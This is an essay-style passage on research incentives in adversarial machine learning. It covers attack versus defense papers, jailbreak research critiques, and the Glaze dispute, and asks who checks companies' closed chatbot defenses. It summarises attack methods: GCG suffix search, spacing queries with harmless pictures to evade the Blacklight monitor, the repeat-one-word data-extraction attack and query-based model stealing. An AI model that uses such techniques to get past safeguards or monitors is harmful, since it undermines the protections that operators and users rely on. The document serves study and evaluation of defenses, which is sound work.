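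More recent figures are lower. BestHub's *Why Do Papers with a '?' in the Title Achieve a 45%* reproduces an analysis of ICLR acceptance rates by keyword. In 2026, the overall acceptance rate was 27.4%, compared with 16.3% for papers matching "security", 13.5% for "backdoor" (a hidden trigger planted in a model), and 10.8% for "poison" (corrupting a model's training data). BestHub is a weak source because it only reposts the analysis, but these figures don't suggest that ICLR reviewers favor security papers. Both attack and defense papers use these keywords, so either type could account for the low rates.

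*An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) also compares ICLR papers by topic and has the same problem. Its "adversarial ML" topic combines papers that mention adversarial attacks with papers that mention adversarial training and certified robustness, which are defenses.

Tran and colleagues also found that ICLR's area chairs were more likely to accept papers from well-known senior authors, and from a few universities, than other papers with the same review scores. If famous researchers wrote a larger share of attack papers than of defense papers, a comparison of acceptance rates that ignored this would make it look as if reviewers preferred attacks. The comparison would also have to allow for chance, since they estimated that only about 66% of the papers accepted in 2020 would have been accepted again by a second set of reviewers.

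Withdrawn papers also make the comparison difficult. Authors withdrew 5,042 papers from ICLR in 2026, or about 26% of all submissions. If researchers withdraw defense papers more often than attack papers after critical reviews, a study that leaves out withdrawn papers would overstate the acceptance rate of defense papers relative to attack papers.

A large preference would be fairly easy to detect. If ICLR accepted 35% of attack papers and 25% of defense papers, a study would need about 330 papers of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold. If the rates were 30% and 25%, it would need about 1,250 of each, so a small preference might be hard to find even in eight years of records.

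ICLR's records are weak evidence about the venues with the largest imbalance, because ICLR is almost evenly balanced, with 0.95 attack papers per defense paper in Zhang's count. To show whether they favor attack papers, the security conferences, where attack papers outnumber defense papers by two or three to one, would have to share their records of rejected papers or at least publish acceptance rates by paper type.

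### Do attack papers get more citations?

Citations also reward researchers, and they could favor attack papers even if conferences treat attacks and defenses equally. Zhang's totals allow a rough comparison. The 644 attack papers received 787 citations from the 16 SoK papers, or 1.22 each, while the 518 defense papers received 563, or 1.09 each. Part of this small lead may come from SoK papers with overlapping subjects. For example, two are about reconstructing private training data from the updates that devices share when they train a model together, and they probably cite many of the same attacks.

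Attack papers also have an advantage in citations, because researchers who propose a defense have to test it against known attacks and cite them. But more citations would not show that reviewers prefer attacks. Tran and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.17) between review scores and later citations among the ordinary accepted papers at ICLR 2020. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues compared the citations of attack and defense papers.

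### The complaint that there are too many attack papers

The field produces many papers, whatever the balance between attacks and defenses. Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, and the continuation at Waseda University had brought the total to about 16,500 a year later.

Some researchers think too many attack papers repeat what is already known. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), an essay presented as a poster at ICLR, Javier Rando compares jailbreak research to a new competition on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures on which researchers competed for years to raise accuracy. Rando argues that jailbreak researchers now compete for slightly higher attack success rates and learn little about why language models fail.

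Rando asks researchers to decide whether they are about to find a new vulnerability or only a better way to exploit an old one. Researchers already know that a chatbot may break its rules when a user asks it to play a role, so they learn very little from another fictional scenario. They also learn very little from a small change that gets an old attack past a patch. Rando points out that researchers still test models with GCG, an early method that searches for a string of text to add to a harmful request, and ignore its slightly improved successors.

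Rando would still accept some jailbreak papers at major conferences, such as those that study a new kind of system or defeat a defense that people claim is robust. The essay gives the example of an attack that reliably gets past Circuit Breakers, which Nasr and colleagues achieved later that year. So Rando's complaint applies much less to break papers than to general attack papers. A conference could have too many jailbreak papers and still have too few careful tests of published defenses, and we can't see this from counts that don't label break papers separately.

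Rando's essay includes several replies from colleagues. One was that even small improvements help train new researchers and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agreed, but thought researchers should choose more promising problems when they can. Another was that people are poor judges of the importance of their own work, so reviewers should help decide. On this view, conferences share some of the responsibility and could reject minor variations.

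Other critics worry about how researchers test their attacks. Zhang cites an SoK paper on membership inference, which means working out whether a model was trained on a particular text. The paper found that many studies claiming strong attacks on language models had weak evaluations. Another SoK paper found that attacks that reconstruct private training data work best in very favorable conditions, such as when each shared update comes from a single example.

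Apruzzese and colleagues found that only 20% of the 88 papers they reviewed had experimented on real machine learning systems. They also looked at phishing pages that had confused a security company's image-based detector. The attackers mostly used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a logo or misspelling "password", and probably did not use the gradient methods common in research. Apruzzese and colleagues mainly object that the field as a whole neglects real systems and the costs that real attackers face. They do not call the papers wrong, and they accept that studying powerful attackers is reasonable.

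One of their cases shows that the number of queries, a standard measure of progress, can mislead because it leaves out the time and expertise an attack requires. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past seven detectors, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed contestant used 608, which an attack paper could present as a 47% improvement. But the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12, while the two winners deliberately waited to see how others did and finished on day 42.

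These criticisms suggest that reviewers accept some attack papers too easily, but reviewers have also accepted defense papers with impossible results, such as the two handwritten-digit papers that Carlini criticized. Low standards for attack papers show a preference only if standards for defense papers are higher. Stricter reviewing of attack papers would lower the ratio of attack to defense papers without adding any defenses. If security venues had published a quarter fewer of the attack papers in Zhang's count, their ratio would have fallen from 2.1 to about 1.6.

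## Does routine breaking discourage defense research?

Some critics believe that the practice of breaking defenses now harms defense research. They argue that because researchers and reviewers expect someone to break every new defense, useful but imperfect ideas are never published. Most of the evidence for this concerns how reviewers treat defenses, and much less of it concerns whether researchers have left the field as a result.

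### Rejection on suspicion

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research and Stony Brook University blame the problem partly on the success of papers that broke defenses, such as the 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues. So many defenses failed that reviewers became skeptical of all new ones, and a defense now has to be "almost perfect" to get published. It must stop both known and future attacks, or at least be too complicated for reviewers to find a flaw in time. Reviewers who suspect a weak evaluation often reject the paper without evidence, since authors can't run enough new experiments in the short reply period. Specialists may still break the defense after the paper is accepted. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that authors have little motivation to improve their defenses.

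Eykholt and colleagues give two examples from ICLR 2020. In one, a reviewer rejected a defense as "merely a clever version of gradient masking", another name for obfuscated gradients, without describing an attack that would defeat it. In the other, a reviewer told the authors to follow the published advice and run adaptive attacks, which the authors had already done. The authors asked how to design a stronger attack and got no answer. Eykholt and colleagues have no connection to either team and take no position on whether the defenses worked.

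Reviewers had good reason to be suspicious in 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defenses they tested. If nine out of ten new defenses are flawed, a reviewer who rejects all of them is right nine times out of ten. But this reviewer also rejects the sound defense, so building a better defense does not improve the authors' chances of acceptance. A reviewer who names a specific attack avoids this problem, because researchers with a sound defense can show that it survives the attack.

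This is the most convincing part of the complaint, but we can't estimate how often it happens from two papers out of the more than 2,500 submitted to ICLR that year.

### The hospital records attack

Eykholt and colleagues think reviewers are much more generous to attack papers. Their main example is *How to Cover up Anomalous Accesses to Electronic Health Records*, which USENIX Security published in 2023. In the paper, a hospital uses a model to catch staff who open patient records without a good reason. The model treats a week of record requests as a network linking staff to patients, and flags unusual links. An attacker, such as a nurse who wants to open one particular record, first opens a series of other records to make that request look normal. These covering requests must also avoid being flagged.

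The attack assumes that the nurse knows exactly how the model works. The attack paper justifies this on the grounds that people can work out a model's details by querying it. Eykholt and colleagues reply that IT staff, not nurses, run a hospital's security software. A nurse would have to ask for access to the model, which is suspicious, and then send it many strange queries. Someone in IT might already have access, but could bypass the model without machine learning.

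The nurse also needs to know what the request log contains. An average week in the study had 82,498 requests. When the attacker knew all of them, the target request succeeded 77% of the time and the covering requests 100%. When the attacker knew only part of the log, these rates fell to 70% and 25%.

Eykholt and colleagues take this part to be 30% of the log, or 24,749 requests. They cite a survey in which doctors saw an average of 20 patients a day. A doctor working all seven days would know roughly 140 of the requests and have to work out more than 24,600 others. The attack paper includes no test of what happens when the attacker gets some of these requests wrong.

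The figure of 140 is probably too low, since doctors may open a record more than once and can see some of what their colleagues do. But even ten times as many requests would be less than 2% of the log, so the objection holds.

It is less clear how typical the example is. Eykholt and colleagues say that it represents the state of the art, and they have some support from Apruzzese and colleagues, who found that only one in five attack or defense papers had experimented on a real system. But Eykholt and colleagues do not examine a defense paper with equally generous assumptions to see whether reviewers rejected it.

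### Protections outside the model

To stop an attacker, a real service can log requests, block suspicious users and ask a person to investigate, as well as make its model more robust. Websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, but the usual test of a defense lets the attacker query the model as often as necessary. Eykholt and colleagues argue that this kind of test keeps researchers from using ordinary security measures. They found that all 31 defenses against adversarial examples in IBM's open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox either filter the model's inputs or change the model.

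To show what monitoring could add, Eykholt and colleagues tested Blacklight, a detector that compares each new picture with recent ones and raises an alert if two are almost the same. Attack programs are easy to notice because they usually send many nearly identical pictures in a row. The detector remembered the last 50 queries. They ran each attack 100 times against an adversarially trained classifier of small photographs. They also tested an attacker who sends harmless pictures between rounds to push the earlier attack pictures out of the detector's memory.

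| Protection | Harmless rounds between attack rounds | Successes with full access to the model | Successes when seeing only its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Blacklight | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Blacklight | 7 | 14 | 16 |
| Blacklight | 15 | 20 | 19 |
| Blacklight | 35 | 25 | 23 |

Blacklight stopped most attackers who ignored it, but attackers who left longer gaps between rounds succeeded almost every time. Without a detector, the full-access attack needed about seven rounds on average, so adding 50 harmless pictures between rounds would take roughly 300 extra pictures, which costs little on a free service.

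Eykholt and colleagues reply that attackers have to guess how much the detector remembers, and that a wrong guess alerts the operator. They believe that slowing an attack down is useful even when the detector can't stop it. They admit that an attacker could split the queries between several accounts, so the detector would have to compare queries across all users. That comparison caused no false alarms on about 132,000 test pictures and voice commands, but real users may send the same picture twice. They also admit that an attacker could send ordinary queries, use the answers to train a copy of the model, and attack the copy in private.

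The field does not forbid monitoring defenses. USENIX Security published Blacklight in 2022, and Carlini himself coauthored a 2020 paper on detecting attacks from a user's past queries. Other researchers published an attack on such detectors in 2023, so monitoring goes through the same cycle of publication and attack as other defenses.

Protections around the model could also be a better investment than a robust model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, use a simple formula to compare the costs. Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model, *p* the share of its inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust. Suppose that every error costs the same and that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. A robust model is then worth having only if

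*A* × *p* > *z*

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to match it. Real robust models are much less accurate. In the experiments by Eykholt and colleagues, adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures from 93.07% to 82.60%, a loss of 10.47 points. More than 11% of all inputs would have to be attacks before that robust model was more accurate overall (0.1047 ÷ 0.9307). The formula also assumes that the robust model is equally accurate on attacks and ordinary inputs, which favors the robust model.

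The result changes if attacks cost more than ordinary mistakes. When a bank's model wrongly approves a loan, an honest borrower may pay the money back, but a fraudster will have moved it abroad. A robust model could then be worthwhile even if attacks are rare. Raff and colleagues still think most companies don't need one, especially since training one can cost 100 to 1,000 times as much. They cite a survey in which only 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to build robust models. Low demand from companies could discourage defense research even if nobody broke defenses.

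### Why attack papers may bring more credit

Zhang suggests that the cause lies in what counts as a contribution. An attack paper can be new by applying a known technique to a new target, and each new language model provides one. A defense paper has to present a method that survives attackers who adapt to it. Attack papers also have a simple story, in which people trust a system and the researchers show that it fails. Defense papers usually report that a method withstood certain attacks, and a later paper can overturn that result.

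Zhang also thinks attacks bring longer-lasting prestige than defenses. People still treat the discovery of a weakness as an insight into how models work after the attack itself is obsolete, but they tend to see a defense as a temporary repair.

Defenses also take more resources to develop than attacks. Researchers can steal the details of a neural network by using fairly ordinary laboratory equipment to measure physical signals from the chip that runs it, such as its power use. Preventing this may require a new chip design, which a university is poorly placed to manufacture. Defenses can also interfere with each other. For example, a method that makes a model more robust may weaken its privacy, so authors may have to test for this too.

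These explanations are plausible, but Zhang infers them from other papers and did not ask researchers why they chose their topics. They also fit general attack papers much better than break papers. Break papers often use existing techniques, so conferences that rewarded only novelty would discourage them along with incremental defenses.

Zhang considers the objection that the field may need many attack papers for now, because nobody can defend a system without knowing how it fails. Attack research can also show that a threat is smaller than people thought, as one study did for attacks that reconstruct private training data. Zhang answers that researchers have already mapped some threats thoroughly, including adversarial examples, and that the gap between attack and defense papers grew as the field matured. This answer is good for the well-mapped threats but weaker for AI agents that read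 email and use tools, because researchers began studying them much more recently.

Another objection is that the field has enough defenses and needs people to turn them into working products. Zhang partly accepts this and would also reward engineering and maintenance, but does not propose a specific way to do so.

### Narrow claims

Carlini, who has broken more defenses than almost anyone, shares some of these complaints. He wrote in 2020 that conferences kept rejecting good defense papers with restricted threat models, and that waiting for one paper to solve the whole problem would not work. He wanted researchers to do "something incremental, well". In 2024, criticizing two defenses that had reported impossible results, he wrote that he was not asking for perfection. Most defenses in security eventually get broken, he said, but usually by an interesting new attack rather than a one-line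 code change like his.

Reviewers can't judge a defense by the attack that eventually breaks it, because they don't know what that attack will be. Other researchers can do this afterwards, when they judge the people who proposed the defense. If a standard attack broke it, they probably tested it badly. If the attack needed a new idea, they have not necessarily done anything wrong, and the field has learned something. Treating these cases differently would discourage careless work without punishing ambitious work.

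Both sides want conferences to accept modest claims, but they disagree about what a defense paper may assume about the attacker. Carlini says authors may choose a restricted threat model, but not which attack other people will use. Eykholt and colleagues object to a related principle in Athalye and colleagues' 2018 study, which says it makes no sense to limit an attacker's computing power artificially, for instance to fewer than several thousand steps.

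Much of this disagreement disappears if somebody can enforce the limit. A service that blocks an account after ten nearly identical pictures restricts its attackers. Authors can claim protection under that condition, and other researchers can check whether opening more accounts gets around it. But nobody can stop attackers who have a copy of the model from running a million steps on their own computers, so authors who assume they won't are just choosing a weak attack.

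The two sides also hold similar views on secrecy. Eykholt and colleagues stress how hard it is to find out how a company's defense works, but they say that researchers should probably always assume that an attacker suspects some kind of detection, and they tested such an attacker themselves. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (2025), a podcast interview, Carlini said that developers now try to build a system around the model so that its mistakes do no harm. He called this mostly the best approach available, and Eykholt and colleagues recommend something very similar.

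### The Glaze dispute

Glaze is a tool that artists use to protect their work from image generators trained to imitate their style. It makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it online. The picture looks almost the same to people, but a generator trained on it should fail to learn the style.

Researchers have published at least two attacks on Glaze. One, IMPRESS, tries to remove the changes Glaze makes to a picture. The Glaze team tested the attackers' code and replied in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023) that the attack had a limited effect except for famous historical artists, whose work the image generators had already learned. They also found problems with how the attackers had measured success.

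The second attack, noisy upscaling, was harder to dismiss. Robert Hönig, Javier Rando, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr published it in June 2024 in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. It adds a lot of random noise to a protected picture and then has an image generator fill in the details, which removes Glaze's changes along with some of the original. It was reasonably effective against version 1.1 of Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth.

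The attackers told the Glaze team about their results before publication, and the team thanked them for this and for their rigorous testing. The team then built its own version of the attack and confirmed that it seriously weakened version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0, though it often damaged pictures, especially faces and textured art. The attackers' own code, once they shared it, produced better pictures, and the team added those results to its public reply. The team also released Glaze 2.1, with changes meant to resist the attack. Flat, smooth styles such as cartoons are still more vulnerable than textured ones.

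The two groups disagreed about whether artists should have such a tool. According to the Glaze team, the paper's main message was that nobody should release a protective tool that others may later break, because imperfect protection is worse than none. The team replied that virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters are all imperfect but useful. It argued that imitation harms artists every day, so a tool can help a great deal before somebody breaks it, and that artists understand they may have to update it and process their pictures again.

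The comparison with virus scanners is weak because an updated scanner protects a computer from then on, while an updated Glaze does nothing for copies of a picture that somebody has already downloaded. Carlini made a similar point in his podcast interview. The artist has to apply the protection first and guess how people will train image generators a year later. The protection may fail just because developers have switched to a better training method, even if nobody is trying to defeat it.

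Carlini's advice in Security Cryptography Whatever was milder than the position the Glaze team described. He thought people who would post their pictures anyway lose nothing by using such a tool, but he worried about artists who post their work only because they trust the protection. Suppose posting a picture is worth $100 to an artist, imitation would cost the artist $1,000, and the protection has a 30% chance of failing. An artist who believes the chance is 5% would post the picture expecting to gain $50, but would actually lose $200 on average. Carlini concluded that people should use these tools but know their limits, and compared them to encryption with a key that is too short, which delays a determined attacker and is still better than nothing.

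The Glaze team promised to be open with artists about the tool's risks and limitations, so here too the two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. Carlini expected large AI companies to more or less follow the rules and not take extra steps to remove the protection, but he expected anyone determined to copy a particular artist to succeed. Glaze could honestly claim to work only against copying by people who don't try to remove the protection, although artists would need to hear quickly about changes in training methods.

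Carlini also published an essay, "Why I Attack," in June 2024, the month the attack on Glaze became public. The essay is about his motivations for security research, according to the show notes for Metacast's *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)*.

The Glaze team kept working on its tool after the attack. In July 2026, the team still described both attacks on the Glaze website and said it had used the second to make the tool more resistant. But artists depend on this team's work, which gives it a strong reason to continue. A doctoral student whose defense has no users might react differently.

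### How cryptographers treat a break

Cryptographers expect their peers to attack the methods they design for keeping information secret. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) relied on such attacks to choose new standards. In 2016 it asked researchers to propose methods that could withstand quantum computers, which may one day break much of today's encryption. It published dozens of proposals and let anyone attack them for years.

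By July 2022, NIST had chosen four methods to standardize and kept four others for further study, including SIKE, which had survived more than a decade of research on the mathematics behind it. At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that recovered a secret key from SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on one processor core. They used a 1997 theorem from pure mathematics that cryptographers had not applied to SIKE. Eurocrypt, a leading cryptography conference, gave them a best paper award in 2023. NIST published three of the four chosen methods as standards in 2024.

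SIKE's defeat meets Carlini's condition, since breaking it took a new idea. Cryptographers still had reason to trust the methods that became standards, because those had faced years of attacks in the same contest. When Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they examined, no new defense gained credibility, though adversarial training, which was already well known, looked better by comparison. Defense researchers may be discouraged mainly because so few defenses survive, and fewer attacks would only hide this.

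Cryptographers also have a larger safety margin, which Carlini explained in his interview by measuring security in bits. A protection has *b* bits of security if an attacker succeeds about once in 2*ᵇ* tries. Cryptographers aim for 128 bits and would abandon a method that lost two of them, even though nobody could break 126 bits either. Ordinary software protections may offer 20 bits, or about one success in a million tries. The best image defenses work about half the time, which is one bit, and Carlini's attacks reduce weaker ones to zero bits.

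Cryptographers can publish a partial break as an early warning and replace the method before anyone is harmed. In machine learning, losing a single bit of security usually means losing the whole defense. Cryptographers can also choose a mathematical problem for its difficulty, while a defended classifier has to recognize cats in whatever photographs people send it. Better rewards for attackers would not remove these differences.

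### Evidence that researchers have been discouraged

Eykholt and colleagues write that the field's suspicion "may discourage authors from exploring future work". They support this with their two rejected papers and with counts of published papers, but they did not survey or interview the people who might be discouraged. Zhang also relies on a count of papers, along with arguments about incentives. Neither study measures whether researchers submit fewer defenses than they used to.

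The available submission figures show no shortage of defense papers. In early 2020, after the 2017 and 2018 studies had broken most of the defenses they examined, Carlini estimated that each major machine learning conference received fifty to a hundred defense papers. At ICLR, that would have been 2% to 4% of all submissions. Researchers have also continued to propose defenses for language models, and Nasr and colleagues tested twelve of them in 2025.

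These figures cannot rule out discouragement. The estimate is rough and more than six years old, and machine learning has grown so much that the number of defense papers could rise while their share of the field falls. Breaking could also change who works on defenses without reducing the number of submissions. If reviewers reject modest papers and accept bold ones, as Carlini complained, careful researchers may leave while overconfident ones stay.

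A better test would count how many researchers whose defenses were broken proposed another within three years, and compare them with researchers from the same conferences whose defenses nobody had attacked. If 50% of the comparison group proposed another defense and only 30% of those with broken defenses did, a study would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 2018 and 2020 studies together broke twenty defenses. Most papers have several authors, so there might be enough people, but coauthors often work on the same projects, so their decisions would not be independent. Interviews would still be necessary to learn whether those who stopped were discouraged, graduated, or found a more interesting problem.

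## Who checks defenses that companies build?

Anyone can download a published defense, run it and try to show that it fails. But the defenses around commercial chatbots and agents belong to the companies that sell the models, and an outside researcher usually cannot read the design, inspect the model or keep a copy to test again later. Researchers therefore have less to gain from breaking these defenses, and much of the checking now happens inside the companies or with their permission.

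### Why breaking a commercial defense earns less credit

Rando and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the move from small classifiers to large language models has made security problems harder to define and to solve. Some of their reasons apply to every language model, and others only to models that companies keep closed.

Companies rarely make claims about a chatbot as exact as the robust accuracy figures in defense papers, so researchers who break its defenses have no clear claim to refute. A company may say that its chatbot resists harmful requests, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and users may type anything. Rando and colleagues mention a user who asks a chatbot to repeat a harmful text. If the chatbot does so, this reveals no important weakness, because the user already had the text. Without an agreed way to distinguish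 this trick from a real attack, a company can always dispute whether its defense has failed.

Researchers often ask a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but the judge can be wrong. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. An attack can also fool both the target and the judge. If a defense blocks every answer that the judge would call harmful, its measured attack success rate is zero, even if it lets through harmful answers that the judge misses. Researchers who can see the defense will notice this, but those who see only a company's chatbot can't tell how closely its hidden filter resembles their judge.

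Outside researchers also know too little to design a good adaptive attack. When Nasr and colleagues gave their search attack the paper and code for the MELON defense, it did clearly better than without them. Companies often publish neither. Zhang quotes an SoK paper on stealing models through queries, in which Nayan and colleagues were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several kinds of attack. Zhang points out that such defenses may well exist, since companies want to protect their products and gain little by explaining how. Zhang's count of papers would miss these defenses but include an outsider's paper attacking the same product.

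Outsiders also can't turn off a company's defense. Nasr and colleagues ran each agent with and without each defense, which showed how much protection came from the defense and how much from the model itself. A commercial chatbot may combine a filter on the user's text, a specially trained model and another filter on the answer. If it refuses a request, the customer doesn't know which part was responsible. If an attack succeeds, every part has failed, but the customer can't easily explain why, and reviewers value that explanation more than the successful attack.

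Rando and colleagues note that companies update their models without announcing it, and often patch them as soon as somebody reports an attack. Suppose an update has a 25% chance of stopping a particular attack in any given month. If researchers take two months to write their paper and ICML takes three more to decide on it, the probability that the attack still works on the day of the decision is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. Researchers who warn the company first, as is customary, lower that chance further. The patches are good for users, as Rando and colleagues acknowledge, but they make it nearly impossible to measure progress from one year to the next.

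In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and others found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI, waited 90 days and published the result in November. Within days, users who tried the same request were getting a warning that it might violate OpenAI's rules, so skeptical readers could no longer repeat the experiment.

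Reviewers and readers then have to rely on saved transcripts and the researchers' word. Mistakes also become harder to find. Other researchers found the error in the 2018 attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning because they could compare the attackers' reconstruction with the real defense. Only the company can make that comparison for a closed product.

Researchers can still win major academic awards for attacking a closed product. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Tramèr and others recovered one layer of two older OpenAI models through ordinary queries, for less than $20. OpenAI confirmed the result, and both OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder. ICML gave the paper a best paper award. But the method was new and had a general lesson, and the company was willing to confirm the result. Someone who jailbreaks the current version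 of a chatbot with a familiar technique usually has none of these advantages.

Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers help reviewers by stating the purpose of their work. A paper that warns about a real danger could be valuable even if nobody can define the harm precisely. A paper meant to advance scientific understanding should instead study a small, well-defined problem, as the field did with tiny pixel changes. The proposal seems sensible, and the first kind of paper could cover a break of a widely used product. But it does not give anybody access to the product, and it leaves the most exact research on problems far from what companies sell.

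Open models, which anyone can download, are a partial substitute for companies' models. In early 2025 Rando and colleagues found few that could act as competent agents, though better ones have appeared since. But a defense that fails on an open model may work on a company's model, or the reverse, and outsiders can't check.

Some people think this secrecy is acceptable because hidden layers of protection make attacks less likely to succeed. Rando and colleagues accept that these layers have clearly protected users, but they object that hiding a system from researchers has led to serious breaches in other areas of security, and that a model can become harder to attack on average while its worst failures remain. Their objection is strongest where a single successful attack could do great damage. If the only risk is that a chatbot might be tricked into swearing, a hidden filter that stops most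 attempts is probably enough.

### Company researchers as attackers

The twelve-defense study by Nasr and colleagues included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich. Company researchers have the best models and plenty of computing power, and their colleagues build the systems that need testing. One of the twelve defenses was Google's Model Armor, and Google DeepMind let its staff publish the paper even though the product failed. The other defenses were ones that anyone could study, and the researchers did not try to break the complete protection around a product such as ChatGPT.

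How freely such people can publish depends on their employers. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explained why he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic after seven years. He believes that research on security flaws should be open by default, and that scientific papers should be free of publicity and legal hedging. He wrote that Google DeepMind's leaders did not share these beliefs, and that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" since he joined. He had kept publishing only because he was willing to push his papers through regardless of the rules.

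This is Carlini's account alone, and he chose not to give details, so outsiders can't tell which papers were delayed or why. He pointed out that from the outside he would have seemed to be publishing just fine, so a publication list reveals little about such delays. He had unusual freedom to push for publication because he could easily find another job. A junior employee in the same situation might have dropped the paper.

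The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and could hold back "strategic" work on generative AI for six months. An unnamed employee said the company had blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation against a rival. An unnamed person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, and said it published them after giving the affected company time to make repairs. A month later, Google DeepMind researchers published *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They had attacked protections for their own model and found that static evaluations overstated how well some of them worked. So the company was not suppressing all such work, although a paper that also presents improvements is easier to approve than one that only reports a failure.

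As Carlini understood it, Anthropic's policy is to publish its safety research and keep private its work on training better models and designing products. The reasoning is that safety should not be a competitive advantage. He had spent more than twenty hours talking to people at every level of the company but had not yet worked there. He admitted that he had received special treatment and did not know whether others would get the same assurances. He advised readers to "never trust a company completely".

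The policy is also hard to apply to a defense, because a defense is both safety research and part of a product. Anthropic has since let Carlini publish work such as the twelve-defense study. It has also removed a lot of confidential evidence from a report by outside evaluators in November 2026, because the information could have helped its competitors.

Carlini could also have started a security nonprofit, for which he had several potential funders, or applied for a university post. He chose a company mainly because he could influence a model's design before its release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising students, and a company job was easier to leave. These are good reasons, and a flaw that an employee finds before release may never harm anyone. But much of the earlier checking of defenses depended on a small group of people, and when they join companies, the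 public learns of the failures they find only if their employers agree.

A company employee who wants to publish a paper breaking a defense probably faces the least resistance if the defense came from a university. A paper about the employer's own product can embarrass the company, and one about a competitor's product can look hostile. These employees may therefore give academic defenses more attention than the number of users justifies.

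### Permission to test

Outsiders who test a product may also break its rules. Anthropic's usage policy forbids jailbreaking without the company's permission, and OpenAI's terms forbid users from bypassing its protections. A researcher who breaks these rules could lose their account and be unable to finish the study. Lawsuits are less likely, but the risk may still deter a student without a university lawyer.

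US researchers tried to reduce the legal risk by asking for an exception to the copyright law that bans breaking digital locks. The Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024. It found that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from the companies' control over accounts and services, which the exception would not have changed.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that companies make two promises to people who test their models in good faith and follow the companies' rules for reporting flaws. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The legal promise is not to sue these testers, and the technical promise is not to close their accounts for the testing. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

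Companies could reasonably object that a criminal would also claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that a company could let universities or other trusted organizations decide who qualifies, and give suspended researchers a way to appeal. This would also stop companies from granting access only to friendly researchers, which was one of the main worries behind the proposal. Testing would be safer, but researchers would still see only the chatbot's answers, and the company could change its protections the next day.

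In 2025 Longpre and many of the same people made a broader proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, modeled on how the software industry handles security flaws. Testers would fill in a standard report describing the system, the flaw and how to reproduce it. Companies would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and protect the people who send them. A coordination center would pass each report to every company that might be affected, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others.

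The standard report could also restore some of the academic reward. If a researcher files a dated report that identifies the version of the system, and the company confirms it, the result remains credible and citable after a patch stops the attack. This depends on the company's cooperation, and reviewers may still consider a confirmed flaw too narrow for a paper.

The most concrete step by a government is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give suitable outside evaluators free access to their most powerful models. They also agree not to take legal action against evaluators or close their accounts for testing in good faith and publishing the results. A company may ask evaluators to delay publication, normally for no more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and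 Meta refused. These terms are close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for, but the companies set the criteria for accepting evaluators, and the safety chapter covers only the most advanced models.

The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The pledge helps the organizations they invite, but a doctoral student who finds a flaw without an invitation still needs a safe harbor.

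### Who pays, and who may publish

Independent checks of companies' defenses can be paid for in several ways. The table compares them with academic papers and with tests by a company's own staff.

| Kind of check | Who pays | Who chooses the target | Who may publish | What a negative finding may cost the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic paper | Universities and research funders | The researcher | The researcher | An account, and the goodwill of colleagues |
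| Company staff | The company | The company and the employee | The employee, if the company approves | Conflict with the employer |
| Company bounty | The company | The company | Often only the company | Nothing, since the finding earns the prize |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The institute, usually with the company's consent | The institute or the company | Future voluntary access |
| METR's work at Anthropic | Donors and public bodies; companies supply free use of models | METR, within what Anthropic opens to it | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | Future access |

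A bounty is the only one of these that reliably pays people for showing that a defense fails. The attack doesn't have to be new, because the company pays for any attack that meets its rules. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get past a new set of filters on all ten forbidden questions. It reported that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying and that nobody succeeded.

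That version of the filters refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a more usable one and invited the public to attack it for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four passed all eight levels of the test, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000, or about $15 per hour worked, though almost all participants received nothing. People with the skills to break such filters could earn far more elsewhere, so many may not have tried.

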